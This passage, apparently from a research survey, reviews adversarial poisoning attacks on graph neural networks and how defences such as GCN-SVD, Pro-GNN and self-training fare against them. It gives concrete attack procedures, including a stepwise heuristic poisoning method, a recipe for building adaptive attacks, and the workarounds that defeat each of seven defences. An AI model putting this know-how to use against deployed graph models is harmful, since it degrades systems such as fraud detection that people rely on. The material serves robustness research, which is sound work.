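Zhan and Pei also ran the four attacks against GCN-Jaccard and two other defences, R-GCN and Pro-GNN. R-GCN represents each node's features as a normal distribution and gives less weight to nodes with a large variance. Pro-GNN, by Jin, Ma and colleagues, repairs the graph while training the model, assuming that a clean graph has few edges and a simple overall structure. BBGA caused the highest error in most settings.

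The journal version keeps the preprint's figures for the undefended GCN and adds a fourth defence, GCN-SVD, against which BBGA did relatively poorly. GCN-SVD breaks the adjacency matrix into components and keeps only the largest, which capture broad patterns such as communities. Zhan and Pei argue that evenly spread edges have little effect on those components, so GCN-SVD discards much of what the attacker changed. Pro-GNN also favours graphs with few large components, yet BBGA did well against it, so their argument may not fully explain the result.

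Across 60 comparisons (three graphs, four rates and five models), BBGA ranked first in 45, second in 2, third in 4 and last in 9. Its average rank was 1.62, compared with 2.40 for Metattack, 2.53 for DICE and 3.45 for random edges. In the statistical test that Zhan and Pei used, a difference in average rank is significant only if it exceeds 0.61. BBGA therefore ranks significantly better than Metattack, while Metattack and DICE do not differ significantly when neither has true labels.

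Only 12 of the comparisons involved GCN-SVD, so at least 3 of the 15 that BBGA did not win involved other defences. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences, so a win by one point on Cora counts as much as a win by ten on Cora-ML.

BBGA's attacker does not adapt to any of these defences except the similarity rule. The surrogate is always an undefended, simplified GCN, so the results against R-GCN, Pro-GNN and GCN-SVD come from transfer attacks.

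### Which parts of the algorithm matter

Zhan and Pei removed components of BBGA in turn and used each reduced version to attack a GCN on Cora. The attack did less damage without the variance filter. It did the least damage when the attacker picked one of the five parts at random for each edge and used only that part's meta-gradient. This second change presumably disables the filter too, because a single score has no variation to measure, so the experiment doesn't show how much the summing contributes by itself.

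They also varied the number of parts, $k$, with 80% of Cora's edges changed. The damage generally grew with $k$, but so did the running time, and they recommend $k = 5$ as a compromise. Each surrogate then trains on 20% of the nodes, twice the share that the defender uses. Using ten parts would match the size of the defender's training set but double the running time.

### Whether the edges are really spread out

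To show that BBGA spreads its edges, Zhan and Pei counted where the changed edges fell for one random split of Cora. At a 20% rate, 1.0% of them joined two training nodes, 18.3% joined a training node to a node outside the training set, and 80.7% touched no training node. Randomly chosen pairs of nodes would give 1%, 18% and 81%. BBGA's proportions hardly changed at higher rates.

However, any attacker who doesn't know how the nodes were randomly split should get roughly these numbers. Even if all the changed edges were concentrated around a few hundred papers, a random tenth of the nodes would contain about a tenth of those papers. The version of Metattack that trained on the first part would probably have passed the same test. The count confirms that BBGA does not favour the defender's training nodes, but showing that the changed edges are evenly spread would require counting them for each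 node.

### Smaller budgets

Yoon and colleagues later tested BBGA at a 5% rate, much closer to what other researchers allow. The table gives a GCN's accuracy. CLGA is a newer attack that also works without labels.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 73.9% | 85.3% | 95.0% |
| Random edges | 82.7% | 73.3% | 84.0% | 91.6% |
| BBGA | 82.7% | 73.4% | 84.9% | 87.7% |
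| CLGA | 81.2% | 72.4% | 84.8% | 88.2% |

On the three citation graphs, BBGA is no better than random edges at this budget. On Cora, the 253 changed edges touch each paper only 0.2 times on average, and choosing them carefully does not make up for that. On Polblogs, BBGA beats random edges by about four points. That graph has no features, so Yoon and colleagues must have dropped or altered the similarity rule there and relied on links to find the clusters. Two political camps may be easier to find that way than seven research topics.

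*Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (2022) introduced CLGA as an attack on contrastive learning, in which a model learns to recognise the same node in two altered copies of a graph. The attacker uses the gradient of that model's loss to pick edges, which requires no clustering and no labels of any kind. The paper reports results comparable to those of attacks that use labels. In Yoon and colleagues' test, CLGA did slightly more damage than BBGA on the citation graphs. However, it lowered accuracy on Cora by only 2.4 points, compared with 6.7 for Metattack.

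## What the attacker pays for spreading or re-aiming the edges

An attacker who expects the defender to avoid the original training nodes can either spread the edges over the whole graph, as BBGA does, or aim them at the nodes the defender will train on instead. Spreading the edges does less damage than Metattack does to a defender who trains on the original nodes. Re-aiming them can do just as much, but only if the attacker correctly guesses which nodes the defender will use and these don't outnumber the original ones.

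### Three targets and two training sets

The table compares the GCN's misclassification rates on Cora with 20% of the edges changed. Most of the figures come from Zhan and Pei's experiments. The rate on the clean graph is about 16.4%.

| Where the attacker puts the edges | Defender trains on the original training nodes | Defender trains on the validation nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Around the training nodes (Metattack) | 44.1% | 19.5% |
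| Around the validation nodes (Metattack) | 19.5% (inferred) | 44.1% (inferred) |
| Over the whole graph (BBGA) | 23.9% | 23.9% |

The middle row follows from symmetry because the two sets are random and equal in size. BBGA has the same figure in both columns because its attacker knows neither set and the defender's split was redrawn for every run.

Against a defender who trains as usual, the attacker should concentrate the edges on the training nodes. The defender's best reply is to train on the validation nodes instead, which cuts the damage from 27.7 points to 3.1. After that switch, a larger budget hardly helps the attacker, since the error reaches only 20.7% with 25% of the edges changed. Spreading the edges then works better for the attacker, but it adds only 7.5 points to the clean error.

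The attacker may not know whether the defender will switch. If the defender switches with probability $p$, concentrating on the training nodes gives an expected error of $44.1 - 24.6p$ percent, which falls below 23.9% only when $p$ exceeds 0.82. An attacker who thinks half of all defenders have heard of validation retraining should therefore ignore that defence and run Metattack.

An attacker who also knows the validation nodes has better options than spreading the edges over the whole graph. They can attack either the training set or the validation set at random, which gives an expected error of 31.8%, or divide the edges between both. Dividing them gives each labelled node about as many false links as a 10% attack on one set, for which Zhan and Pei measured an error of 28.4%. Of the three targets, the whole graph is the best choice only for an attacker who can't tell which nodes have labels.

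A much larger budget does not compensate for spreading the edges. With 80% of Cora's edges changed, BBGA raises the error to 37.1%, seven percentage points below the error Metattack causes by changing a quarter as many. Some of this gap must come from other restrictions on BBGA's attacker, which does not know the true labels or the data split and cannot link papers that share almost no words.

### Changing only the location

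Another of Zhan and Pei's experiments removes that difficulty. They ran Metattack with the same knowledge and budget, but in one version every changed edge had to touch a training node, and in the other none could. The table gives the GCN's misclassification rate with 20% of the edges changed.

| Graph | No restriction | Edges must touch a training node | Edges must avoid training nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
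| Cora | 42.9% | 44.2% | 25.0% |
| Citeseer | 38.0% | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Cora-ML | 53.0% | 52.5% | 29.3% |

Without access to the training nodes, the attacker does 18 points less damage on Cora, 9 less on Citeseer and 24 less on Cora-ML. Metattack and BBGA differed by 20 points on Cora, so location probably explains most of that gap, and the missing labels and the similarity rule explain little of it. Confining the attack to the training nodes does not weaken it overall. Across 15 combinations of graph and budget, the confined attack did more damage in seven and the unrestricted attack in eight.

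The attack that avoids training nodes isn't quite a spread attack, because it leaves a tenth of the graph alone and still uses a known training set to pick its edges. But its edges can fall on validation nodes as easily as on test nodes, so switching sets would probably not help the defender much, though Zhan and Pei did not test this.

In the preprint, Zhan and Pei tested two versions of DICE, an attack that picks edges at random by class, and gave both Cora's true labels. The first version changed edges anywhere in the graph, while the second placed 10% of its changes between two training nodes and 90% between a training node and another node, roughly as Metattack does. The second version was only slightly more harmful at low perturbation rates, but at a 50% rate the misclassification rate it caused was 56% higher in relative terms.

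Li and colleagues made a similar change to both DICE and random edges and reported a significant improvement at rates up to 20%. On Cora, they moved the edges to the training nodes. On OGBN-ArXiv, where the test set is smaller than the training set, they moved the edges to the test nodes, and the improvement was larger. Both they and Zhan and Pei published these results only as charts, so it is hard to tell how much the two papers disagree about small budgets.

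Placing changes near training nodes isn't enough by itself, however. In Zhan and Pei's runs on Cora, PGD at a 20% rate placed 93% of its changes next to training nodes and raised the error to 27.2%. DICE, which used true labels but didn't favour any part of the graph, reached 25.0%. PGD targeted the right nodes but chose its edges much less effectively than Metattack did.

### Attacking with the wrong split

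An attacker can aim at the training nodes only if they know which nodes are in the training set. Li and colleagues removed this knowledge by running Metattack and PGD on a random split unrelated to the one the defender later used. Both attacks became much weaker on Cora and Citeseer, with effects close to those of random edges. These results also appear only in a chart, but they agree with Zhan and Pei's tests, in which Metattack had a small advantage over random edges when it was given neither the labels nor the split.

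Li and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that an attacker who spreads the edges to get around STRG will do little damage. But Metattack with the wrong split still concentrates its edges around 10% of the nodes, and on Cora only about 25 of those 248 papers would also be in the defender's training set. The experiment shows how much damage an attacker loses by aiming at the wrong nodes, which may be more than it would lose by spreading the edges on purpose. An attacker who has labels but not the split could run DICE over the whole graph, which did more damage than random edges in Zhan and Pei's tests.

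Tests that limit the attacker's knowledge do not always hide the split between labelled and unlabelled nodes. Zügner and Günnemann tested Metattack with an attacker who sees only 30% of the nodes, but they built that subgraph outwards from the labelled nodes, so the attacker still had the most important information.

Newer attacks on the training nodes also rely on the training labels. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023) introduced GraD, one of the successors to Metattack that Yoon and colleagues tested. The paper reports a success rate 3–4% higher than Meta-Self's with 5% of the edges changed, and lists the training labels among the three things the attacker needs. As such attacks improve, an attacker gives up more effectiveness by doing without the labels.

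Li and colleagues conclude that leaking the train/test split is a severe security risk. The defender loses nothing by keeping it secret, but an outsider can sometimes guess which nodes have labels. For instance, a bank's confirmed fraud cases probably include the accounts that customers have complained about.

### A concentrated attack without gradients

An attacker who does know the split can do a lot of damage with very little computation. Li and colleagues designed a heuristic attack that uses the location of Metattack's edges but none of its gradients. With a small training set, the attacker does the following:

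1. Train an ordinary GCN and use its predictions as labels for the nodes whose classes are unknown.
2. Keep only the nodes with fewer links than average, and divide them into training nodes and other nodes.
3. Link random pairs of training nodes from different classes until a fixed share of the budget is spent.
4. Spend the rest on random links between a training node and a node of another class outside the training set.

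Each region's share of the edges is proportional to its number of node pairs. With 10% of the nodes in training, 1% of all pairs join two training nodes and 18% join a training node to a node outside the training set. The attacker therefore places 1/19 of the edges between training nodes and 18/19 between training and other nodes. On Citeseer at a 20% rate, that is about 39 and 695 edges. Metattack places a larger share between training nodes, but the overall pattern is similar.

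The attacker prefers nodes with few links because one false neighbour changes them more. In a plain average over a node and its neighbours, a false neighbour gets a weight of 1/3 if the node had one genuine neighbour and 1/10 if it had eight.

Li and colleagues found that this attack was about as harmful as Metattack on Citeseer, and more harmful at low rates. They do not report results for it on Cora, where their tests showed that Metattack depends heavily on the meta-gradient to choose among edges near the training nodes, so it is unclear whether random choices would do as well there. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) still uses the attack, alongside Metattack and GraD, to test a new defence.

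The table compares running times, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | Citeseer, 5% | Citeseer, 20% | OGBN-ArXiv, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 129 s | 549 s | Out of memory |
| PGD | 7.1 s | 7.2 s | Out of memory |
| Heuristic | 0.06 s | 0.25 s | 22.5 s |
| DICE | 0.04 s | 0.05 s | 56.8 s |

Metattack's time grows with the budget because the attacker retrains the surrogate for every edge, while PGD takes the same number of rounds whatever the budget. BBGA, which isn't in the table, trains $k = 5$ surrogates for each edge. If each takes as long to train as Metattack's, a 20% BBGA attack on Citeseer would need about 46 minutes, plus clustering time.

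Computing time would not deter an attacker on a small graph. The attacker poisons the graph only once, and 46 minutes of computing takes less effort than creating 700 false citations. Computation matters more on large graphs, where the gradient attacks in the table don't fit in memory and the attacker can use only the simple rules.

### Covering more of the graph

Spreading or re-aiming the edges usually means covering more nodes. In the proof of their theorem, Li and colleagues show that an attacker who adds a share $\Delta$ of edges among a share $t$ of the nodes gives each of those nodes $a = \Delta k/t$ false neighbours, where $k$ is the number of links per node. Turned around, this gives the budget needed for a chosen level of damage per node:

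$$\Delta = \frac{a\,t}{k}.$$

The budget the attacker needs grows in proportion to the share of nodes covered. The theorem assumes that both ends of each false edge are among the covered nodes. If only one end is covered, as with most of Metattack's edges, the attacker needs twice as many false edges. The table shows the budget needed on Cora to give every covered node two false neighbours.

| Nodes covered | Both ends among them | One end among them |
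|---|---|---|
| 248 training nodes | 248 edges (5%) | 496 edges (10%) |
| 497 training and validation nodes | 497 edges (10%) | 994 edges (20%) |
| 560 nodes pseudo-labelled by STRG | 560 edges (11%) | 1,120 edges (22%) |
| All 2,485 nodes | 2,485 edges (49%) | Not possible |

In the last row, the attack covers the whole graph, so both ends of every edge are covered nodes. It therefore needs about five times as many edges as an attack like Metattack, although it involves ten times as many nodes.

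This also explains why BBGA falls short even when it changes 80% of the edges. Metattack changes about 4.3 links per training node when it changes 20% of the edges, while BBGA at 80% changes about 3.3 links per node across the whole graph. To average 4.3 across all nodes, BBGA would have to change about 5,400 edges, more than Cora originally contains.

### When every node shifts alike

Li and colleagues attribute an attack's effectiveness to the distribution shift between training and test nodes. Zhan and Pei found a similar gap on Cora when they measured the share of each node's neighbours that belong to its own class. After Metattack had changed 25% of the edges, this share averaged 42.4% for training nodes and 70.3% for the others.

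On this view, a spread attack is weak because it moves training and test nodes in the same direction. Li and colleagues use this to explain why DICE does less damage than Metattack. But their measure doesn't count harm that falls equally on both groups. In their simplified graph, each node has four neighbours, three of them from its own class. If the attacker gives every node three more neighbours from the other class, each node averages over eight nodes, including itself, with four from each class. Training and test nodes still have identical distributions, so the distribution shift is zero. But the two classes now have identical distributions too, so no classifier that uses these averages can do better than guessing.

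For smaller budgets, the classes move closer together without merging. If every node gains $a$ false neighbours, the distance between the average community features of the two classes is

$$\left(\frac{2(1+hk)}{k+1+a} - 1\right)(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $h$ is the share of a node's neighbours in its own class and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the average features of the two classes. On the clean graph, this is 60% of the distance between $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. After the attacker adds 20% more edges, evenly and always between classes, $a$ is 0.8 and the figure falls to 38%. Averaging over more nodes also reduces the random variation a little, which helps the defender.

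This gives a rough prediction of the error after the attack. If the features are just informative enough for the best classifier to have a 16.4% error on the clean graph, its error would rise to about 25%. DICE with true labels caused an error of 25.0% on Cora at this rate. The match is partly luck, since Cora has seven classes, its nodes have very different numbers of links, and DICE also deletes edges. But it does show that an attack can cause moderate damage without any shift between training and test nodes. Retraining on other nodes cannot undo that damage, because their neighbourhoods are no better.

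### Two limits on spread attacks

In the journal version of their paper, Zhan and Pei prove two results, which they call trade-offs, about what an attacker gives up by spreading the edges.

The first concerns the budget. They reason that in a two-layer GCN, a new edge influences the two nodes it joins and all their neighbours. They prove that finding the fewest new edges that together influence every node in the graph is as hard as Set-Cover, the classic problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible. No known fast method always finds the smallest number of edges.

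The attacker can come reasonably close to the best solution, though, by repeatedly adding the edge that reaches the most nodes not yet influenced. Zhan and Pei ignored nodes with more than five links, because such nodes are hard to attack, so one edge could reach at most 12 nodes. Under that limit, this method needs at most 3.1 times as many edges as the best solution, so dividing its edge count by 3.1 gives a lower bound on the number of edges needed.

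| Graph | Edges found by the simple method | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 702 (13.9%) | 226 (4.5%) |
| Citeseer | 604 (16.5%) | 195 (5.3%) |
| Cora-ML | 1,006 (12.6%) | 325 (4.1%) |

Zhan and Pei describe these shares as relatively high, but the shares are within the budgets researchers usually allow. Most of the lower bound for Cora follows from counting, since reaching 2,485 nodes at 12 per edge takes at least 208 edges. The difficulty of finding the shortest list of edges does little to stop an attacker, who doesn't need the very shortest one. The main obstacle, as Zhan and Pei point out, is that influencing a node once is rarely enough to make the GCN misclassify it. The 702 edges in the table would reach every node on Cora, but giving each node two false neighbours would take 2,485 edges.

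The second trade-off helps to explain why BBGA did relatively poorly against GCN-SVD, which keeps only the largest components of the adjacency matrix, as measured by their singular values. Suppose an attacker adds four edges. If the edges share no nodes, the matrix of changes has eight nonzero singular values, all equal to 1. If all four edges meet at one node, it has only two, both equal to 2. The squares add up to 8 in both cases, twice the number of edges, but in the second case the total is concentrated in two larger components. A defence that discards small components is therefore more likely to remove the changes when the edges share no nodes.

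Zhan and Pei prove a general version for two attackers who add the same number of edges, one spreading them evenly and the other concentrating them. They assume that the number of new edges per node and the number of new neighbours shared by two nodes both vary less under the even attack. The squared singular values of the matrix of added edges then have the same total under both attacks but vary less under the even one. This suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that the even attack's largest singular values are smaller. They then use a standard inequality to argue that the concentrated attack can change the largest components of the poisoned graph more. The inequality gives only an upper limit on that change, so it doesn't show that a particular concentrated attack will get past GCN-SVD.

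The edges that get around validation retraining may therefore be easier for another defence to remove. An attacker could keep some of the large components by connecting many of the new edges to the same few nodes, chosen without regard to the split, but those edges would then cover fewer of the nodes the defender might train on.

### Aiming at the pseudo-labelled nodes

Li and colleagues assume that an attacker trying to bypass STRG will spread the edges, and they write that this attacker will fail. But STRG's GCN trains on only about 560 of Cora's 2,485 papers, and an attacker may be able to predict which ones.

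STRG chooses which papers to pseudo-label using an MLP that relies only on the words in each paper and the original training labels. Metattack's attacker has both, so they can train their own MLP, take the 80 most confident predictions for each class, and run Metattack with these papers and pseudo-labels in place of the training set. The two MLPs start from different random weights, so the attacker's list won't match the defender's exactly, but it should overlap heavily because the most confident predictions tend to be the most stable. The attacker can also average several MLPs to improve their list.

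Adapting in this way takes hardly any extra computation. Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their study partly because an adaptive poisoning attack would have to differentiate through many simulated attacks for each training run. An attack on STRG does not have to do this. The changed edges have no effect on the MLP, so the pseudo-labels stay fixed throughout the attack, and the second step is ordinary GCN training, which Metattack already handles.

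There seems to be no published test of this attack, so any figure for its effect is an estimate. Lee and Park attacked self-trained models directly, but after the models had been trained on a clean graph. The closest poisoning results are Li and colleagues' tests with larger training sets, because STRG's 560 papers are 22.5% of Cora. With 10% of the edges changed, Metattack lowered the GCN's accuracy from 85.67% to 80.35% when 20% of the nodes were in training, and by 5.7 points when 30% were. An attack aimed at STRG's papers might therefore lower its accuracy by five or six points with the same share of edges changed. Ordinary Metattack lowers an undefended GCN's accuracy by 11.9 points and STRG's by almost nothing.

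As a rough estimate from the formula for false neighbours per node, spreading a 20% budget over 22.5% of the nodes changes each of them about as much as concentrating a 9% budget on a tenth of the nodes. An attack of that strength would lower an ordinary GCN's accuracy by about 11 points. STRG's accuracy would then fall to about 72%, compared with 77.7% under Metattack aimed at the original training nodes.

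The same attack would probably have little effect on Citeseer. STRG uses 480 of Citeseer's 2,110 papers, or 22.7%. Metattack at a 10% rate lowered accuracy by 2.5 points when 20% of the nodes were in training and by half a point when 30% were.

All these estimates assume that STRG's training papers behave like a random sample with true labels. Some of the pseudo-labels are wrong, which could make the GCN easier to attack. But the chosen papers have vocabulary typical of their class, so their own words may partly offset the false links. If the defender's MLP also selects some of the original training papers, the attacker can predict those too.

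Aiming at the pseudo-labelled papers may not be much better than ignoring the defence. When Zhan and Pei barred Metattack from the training nodes, it still raised the error on Cora to 21.2% at a 10% rate and 25.0% at 20%, about five and nine points above the clean error. That attack was aimed at an ordinary GCN, but its edges would also fall on the papers STRG pseudo-labels. By these figures, predicting which papers the defender will choose would gain the attacker only a point or two. STRG would still roughly halve the damage Metattack does to an undefended GCN on Cora, but the attack would still add nine or more points of error at a 20% rate.

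The defender can make the prediction harder by drawing 80 papers per class at random from the 160 that the MLP labels most confidently. The attacker would then have to cover 1,120 papers to be sure of reaching the 560 selected. Alternatively, the defender could train on every unlabelled node, as the self-training method in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* does. The labels would still have to come from an MLP, whereas that method takes them from a graph model trained on the poisoned links. This would leave the attacker no small group to target, but the GCN would also train on the papers whose topics were hardest for the MLP to recognise.

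## Seven defences under attacks built to beat them

The attack on STRG's pseudo-labelled papers has only been estimated, but Mujkanovic and colleagues built and ran adaptive attacks on seven older defences. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked one or two from most categories, mainly by citations and whether the code was public. They chose all seven before running any experiments, so they didn't pick them for being weak. They tested on Citeseer and a graph they call Cora ML, although its 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges match Zhan and Pei's Cora.

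None of the seven defences changes which nodes supply the training labels, so the results don't apply directly to Flip-GCN or STRG. However, the same method can be used to build attacks on them.

### What the defences do

Three of the defences change the graph, and Zhan and Pei tested all three too. GCN-Jaccard deletes edges between dissimilar papers, and GCN-SVD keeps only the largest components of the adjacency matrix (50 here). Mujkanovic and colleagues call these two Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN. Pro-GNN repairs the graph during training and favours links between papers with similar features.

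GRAND changes how the model is trained. The defender repeatedly blanks out the features of randomly chosen nodes, averages the remaining features over neighbourhoods of increasing size, and trains an MLP on the results. The loss also penalises the MLP for giving the same node different predictions in different random versions.

The other three defences change the architecture. GNNGuard reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes before each layer, and R-GCN reduces the weight of features with a large variance. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with a smooth version of the median, so one unusual neighbour has less influence.

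### From a defence to an attack

The attacker in these experiments has full knowledge of the model and the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend the following steps:

1. Work out how the defence operates and what it filters or penalises.
2. Try cheap attacks first, such as edges that broke a similar model. For a single target node, try every possible change near it and keep the most harmful.
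3. Attack the defended model with gradients. For poisoning, differentiate through the defender's training run, as Metattack does.
4. Replace or remove any step of the defence that blocks the gradient or makes it unstable.
5. Choose an attack loss that rewards new errors.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as its learning rate and number of rounds.

The attacker simplifies the defence only while searching for edges. The final test uses the complete defence, and for each budget the researchers keep the strongest attack they found.

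The fifth step matters because an attacker who maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, wastes edges on papers the model already misclassifies. If the model gives a paper's true class a probability of 1%, lowering that to 0.1% raises the loss by 2.3 but causes no new error. Lowering another paper's probability from 55% to 45% raises the loss by only 0.2, although it may flip the prediction.

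Instead, Mujkanovic and colleagues mostly use the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. For attacks on the whole test set, they often pass the margin through the tanh function, which levels off for papers far from the decision boundary.

For poisoning, they ran Metattack and a new attack called Meta-PGD. Like PGD, Meta-PGD gives every pair of nodes a fractional change, but it adjusts the fractions using the meta-gradient. This means early changes can be revised, which Metattack doesn't allow. Meta-PGD was slightly more successful overall, though not against every defence. When they trained the model inside Metattack with Adam, a popular optimiser, the attack did less damage than edges copied from an evasion attack. Training it with plain gradient descent instead made the attack much stronger.

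The table shows the main obstacle in each defence and how they got around it.

| Defence | Obstacle for the attacker | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | The filter deletes edges between dissimilar papers | None needed for gradient attacks, because the gradient of a deleted edge is zero |
| GCN-SVD | The gradient of the decomposition is unstable | Give each edge a fixed weight instead |
| Pro-GNN | Training is slow and includes a step without a usable gradient | Leave out that step and start from edges that work against a GCN |
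| GRAND | Random blanking makes the gradient noisy | Reuse the same random numbers and start from edges that work against Pro-GNN |
| GNNGuard | The filter hides edges between dissimilar nodes, and the calculation is numerically unstable | Let the gradient through the filter and raise a small constant from 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| R-GCN | Differentiating through training is numerically unstable | Raise a small constant from 0.00000001 to 0.01 |
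| Soft-Median-GDC | Pairs without a link have no gradient | Measure each node's distance to all nodes during the attack |

The attack on Pro-GNN needed the most adjustment. Edges that PGD found against one trained copy did little harm to a copy trained from a different random seed, so Mujkanovic and colleagues trained several copies and attacked one at random in each round. BBGA's attacker has a similar problem because it does not know the defender's split, and it deals with this by training on five parts of the graph.

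### How GCN-SVD fails

GCN-SVD is based on a pattern in Nettack, the 2018 attack on single nodes by Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann. Nettack's edges mostly affect the small components of the adjacency matrix, so a defender who discards those components removes much of the attack. An attacker who knows this can look for edges that survive the filter.

Let $v_1, \dots, v_{50}$ be the singular vectors that the defence keeps. A new link between papers $i$ and $j$ moves row $i$ of the adjacency matrix one unit along coordinate $j$, and row $j$ one unit along coordinate $i$. Mujkanovic and colleagues calculate how much of each movement remains after the defender projects it onto the 50 vectors, and take the average:

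$$P_{jj} = \sum_{k=1}^{50} v_{k,j}^2, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}.$$

They then replace the decomposition with

$$\mathrm{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W,$$

where LRA is the low-rank approximation, $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The attacker computes $W$ from the clean graph, so no gradient has to pass through the decomposition. This works only if the changes leave the direction of the main singular vectors roughly the same, which Mujkanovic and colleagues found to be true in practice.

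The values of $P_{jj}$ add up to 50, the number of vectors. Cora has 2,485 nodes, so the average value is about 0.02, and an edge between two average papers almost disappears. Well-connected papers can have much higher values. Suppose one paper is linked to 100 others that have no other links, and the defence keeps both of this star's components. The central paper then has a value of 1 and each of the others 0.01. A new edge between the central paper and an average paper elsewhere has a weight of about 0.5, 25 times that of an edge between two average papers.

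The strongest attacks on GCN-SVD connected papers that had very many links. This agrees with Zhan and Pei's finding that edges which share nodes produce larger components than edges which don't. It also suggests that BBGA could do better against this defence if its attacker multiplied each score by $W$. This requires only the graph and the number of components, but the changed edges would then gather around well-connected papers.

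With 2.5% of Cora's edges changed before training, GCN-SVD's accuracy fell to 24%. With 5% changed after training, it fell to 9%, worse than random guessing among seven classes. Li and colleagues measured 76% for an undefended GCN after Metattack changed 5% of the edges before training. Their attacker knew less, but the difference is so large that GCN-SVD seems to make the model easier to attack.

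GCN-SVD's designers had tried an adaptive attack themselves. It made fractional changes throughout the adjacency matrix, although a real attacker could only add or remove edges, and it still did less damage.

### Accuracy under poisoning and evasion

To make the comparison fair, Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned both the defences and the undefended GCN for robustness to adaptive attacks without sacrificing clean accuracy. For the transfer attacks on the whole test set, they ran several attacks against an ordinary GCN and transferred the strongest at each budget. Their transfer attacks should therefore be stronger than those in most papers.

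The average drop of about 40% is in robustness, not in percentage points of accuracy. For attacks on the whole test set, robustness is the area between the curve of accuracy against the attacker's budget and the accuracy of an MLP, which ignores the edges. The area ends where the curve reaches the MLP's accuracy, because beyond that point the defender would do better to discard the graph.

Suppose a model has 84% accuracy on the clean graph and an MLP has 60%. If the model's accuracy falls in a straight line and reaches 60% at a budget of 10% under a transfer attack but at 6% under an adaptive one, the area between its accuracy curve and the MLP's accuracy is 40% smaller under the adaptive attack. At a budget of 2.5%, however, the model's accuracies under the two attacks are 78% and 74%, only four points apart.

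Mujkanovic and colleagues show the accuracy of most defences only in charts. The adaptive attacks did significantly more damage in 85% of cases, across both poisoning and evasion and for attacks on single nodes and on the whole test set. Almost half of the defences ended up less accurate than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as accurate. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their designers had reported. GRAND also did better on Citeseer than on Cora.

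Attacks adapted to most of these defences therefore do almost as much damage as they would without the defence. Having to avoid the training nodes weakens an attack much more, as Zhan and Pei's restricted version of Metattack showed. This is probably because feature filters leave plenty of harmful edges available. For example, the adaptive attacks on GCN-Jaccard linked papers from different classes as often as the attacks on an undefended GCN did, even though the papers they linked had to share words.

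The attackers also adapted to GNNGuard by linking nodes with very similar features. They deleted more edges against GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC than against a GCN.

These results are still only upper bounds on the robustness of the defences and the GCN. The GCN's bound is probably closer to its true robustness, because researchers have spent years attacking GCNs. Stronger attacks could make the defences look even worse relative to the GCN.

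### The perturbed graphs as a minimum test

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the graphs their attacks produced so that other researchers can test new defences on them. If a defence loses its advantage on any of these graphs, it isn't robust at that budget, and nobody needs a new attack to show it. On the project page, Mujkanovic and colleagues say the collection offers "a first glance at a model's robustness".

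The test is useful because some attacks transfer well. Graphs designed to defeat Pro-GNN also did a lot of damage to other models. For poisoning, the attacks on Pro-GNN and R-GCN together almost always transferred better than those on any other two models. Even so, in 15 of 16 cases the most effective attack on a model was the one designed for it.

Passing the test proves little, because a new defence may have a weakness that none of the existing attacks exploit. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that GCN-SVD would partly pass if they removed the graphs designed for it. Defences that train on different nodes would also have an advantage, because the poisoned graphs target models that train on the original training nodes. Flip-GCN would probably do well on these graphs for the same reason it does well against Metattack, but this would not show how well it resists an attacker who targets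 the validation nodes.

### The cost of an adaptive attack

Designing the attack can take more effort than running it. The first working attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to develop, and the one on GCN-SVD took three days. Most of the experiments finish within a few hours, although those with Pro-GNN and GRAND need several days on a graphics card. Once someone has found a way around a defence, other attackers can reuse it.

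The attacker doesn't always need full knowledge of the model. For example, the weights used to attack GCN-SVD come from the graph and don't depend on what the model has learned.

Larger graphs require approximations. Mujkanovic and colleagues used PRBCD to attack a version of GCN-Jaccard on OGBN-ArXiv. The defence somewhat resisted a transfer attack but did slightly worse than an undefended GCN under the adaptive attack. They ran this test with a single random seed and took the edges for the poisoning test from an evasion attack, which avoided differentiating through training.

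The evaluation left out adversarial training, partly because of the computation required. If the defender trains for 200 steps and simulates a 20-step attack at each one, an adaptive poisoner must differentiate through 4,000 attack steps as well as the training itself. Metattack differentiates through only 100 training steps for each edge.

They had two other reasons. A defender who starts from a poisoned graph might reinforce the attacker's changes by training the model to behave consistently on similar graphs. They also considered adversarial training for graphs an unsolved problem, because the gains reported so far came from additions such as self-training.

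### Whether self-training is as hard to attack

Multi-stage self-training has a milder version of the same problem. STRG avoids it because its pseudo-labels don't depend on the edges. If a GCN produces the pseudo-labels, as in Li, Han and Wu's original method, an edge can affect the first model's predictions, the choice of confident nodes and the training of the second model.

Choosing the most confident nodes blocks the gradient because a small change usually leaves the choice unchanged. One solution, based on the fourth step in the recipe, is to include every node during the attack and weight its predicted label by the model's confidence. The attacker can then differentiate through both training runs. If each run takes 100 steps, two stages take 200 steps and five take 500. Extra stages add computation, whereas adversarial training multiplies it because every training step requires a simulated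 attack.

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to keep the pseudo-labels fixed while choosing a batch of edges, then update the pseudo-labels before the next batch. The attacker would miss edges whose main effect is to corrupt the pseudo-labels, but would need little more computation than Metattack. Mujkanovic and colleagues' study includes neither approach, so it is unclear how well they would work.

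Even if both approaches failed, self-training would not necessarily be robust. A harmful graph within the attacker's budget is harmful whether or not the attacker can find it by following a gradient. Researchers studying image classifiers learned this when they broke seven of nine defences that had relied on obscuring the gradient. GCN-SVD also has an unstable gradient, which delayed its attackers by a few days but did not protect it. The difficulty of attacking a defence may deter someone with limited skill or computing power, but the defender can't use it to estimate how accurate the model would remain under a better attack.

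### Equal tuning in 2026

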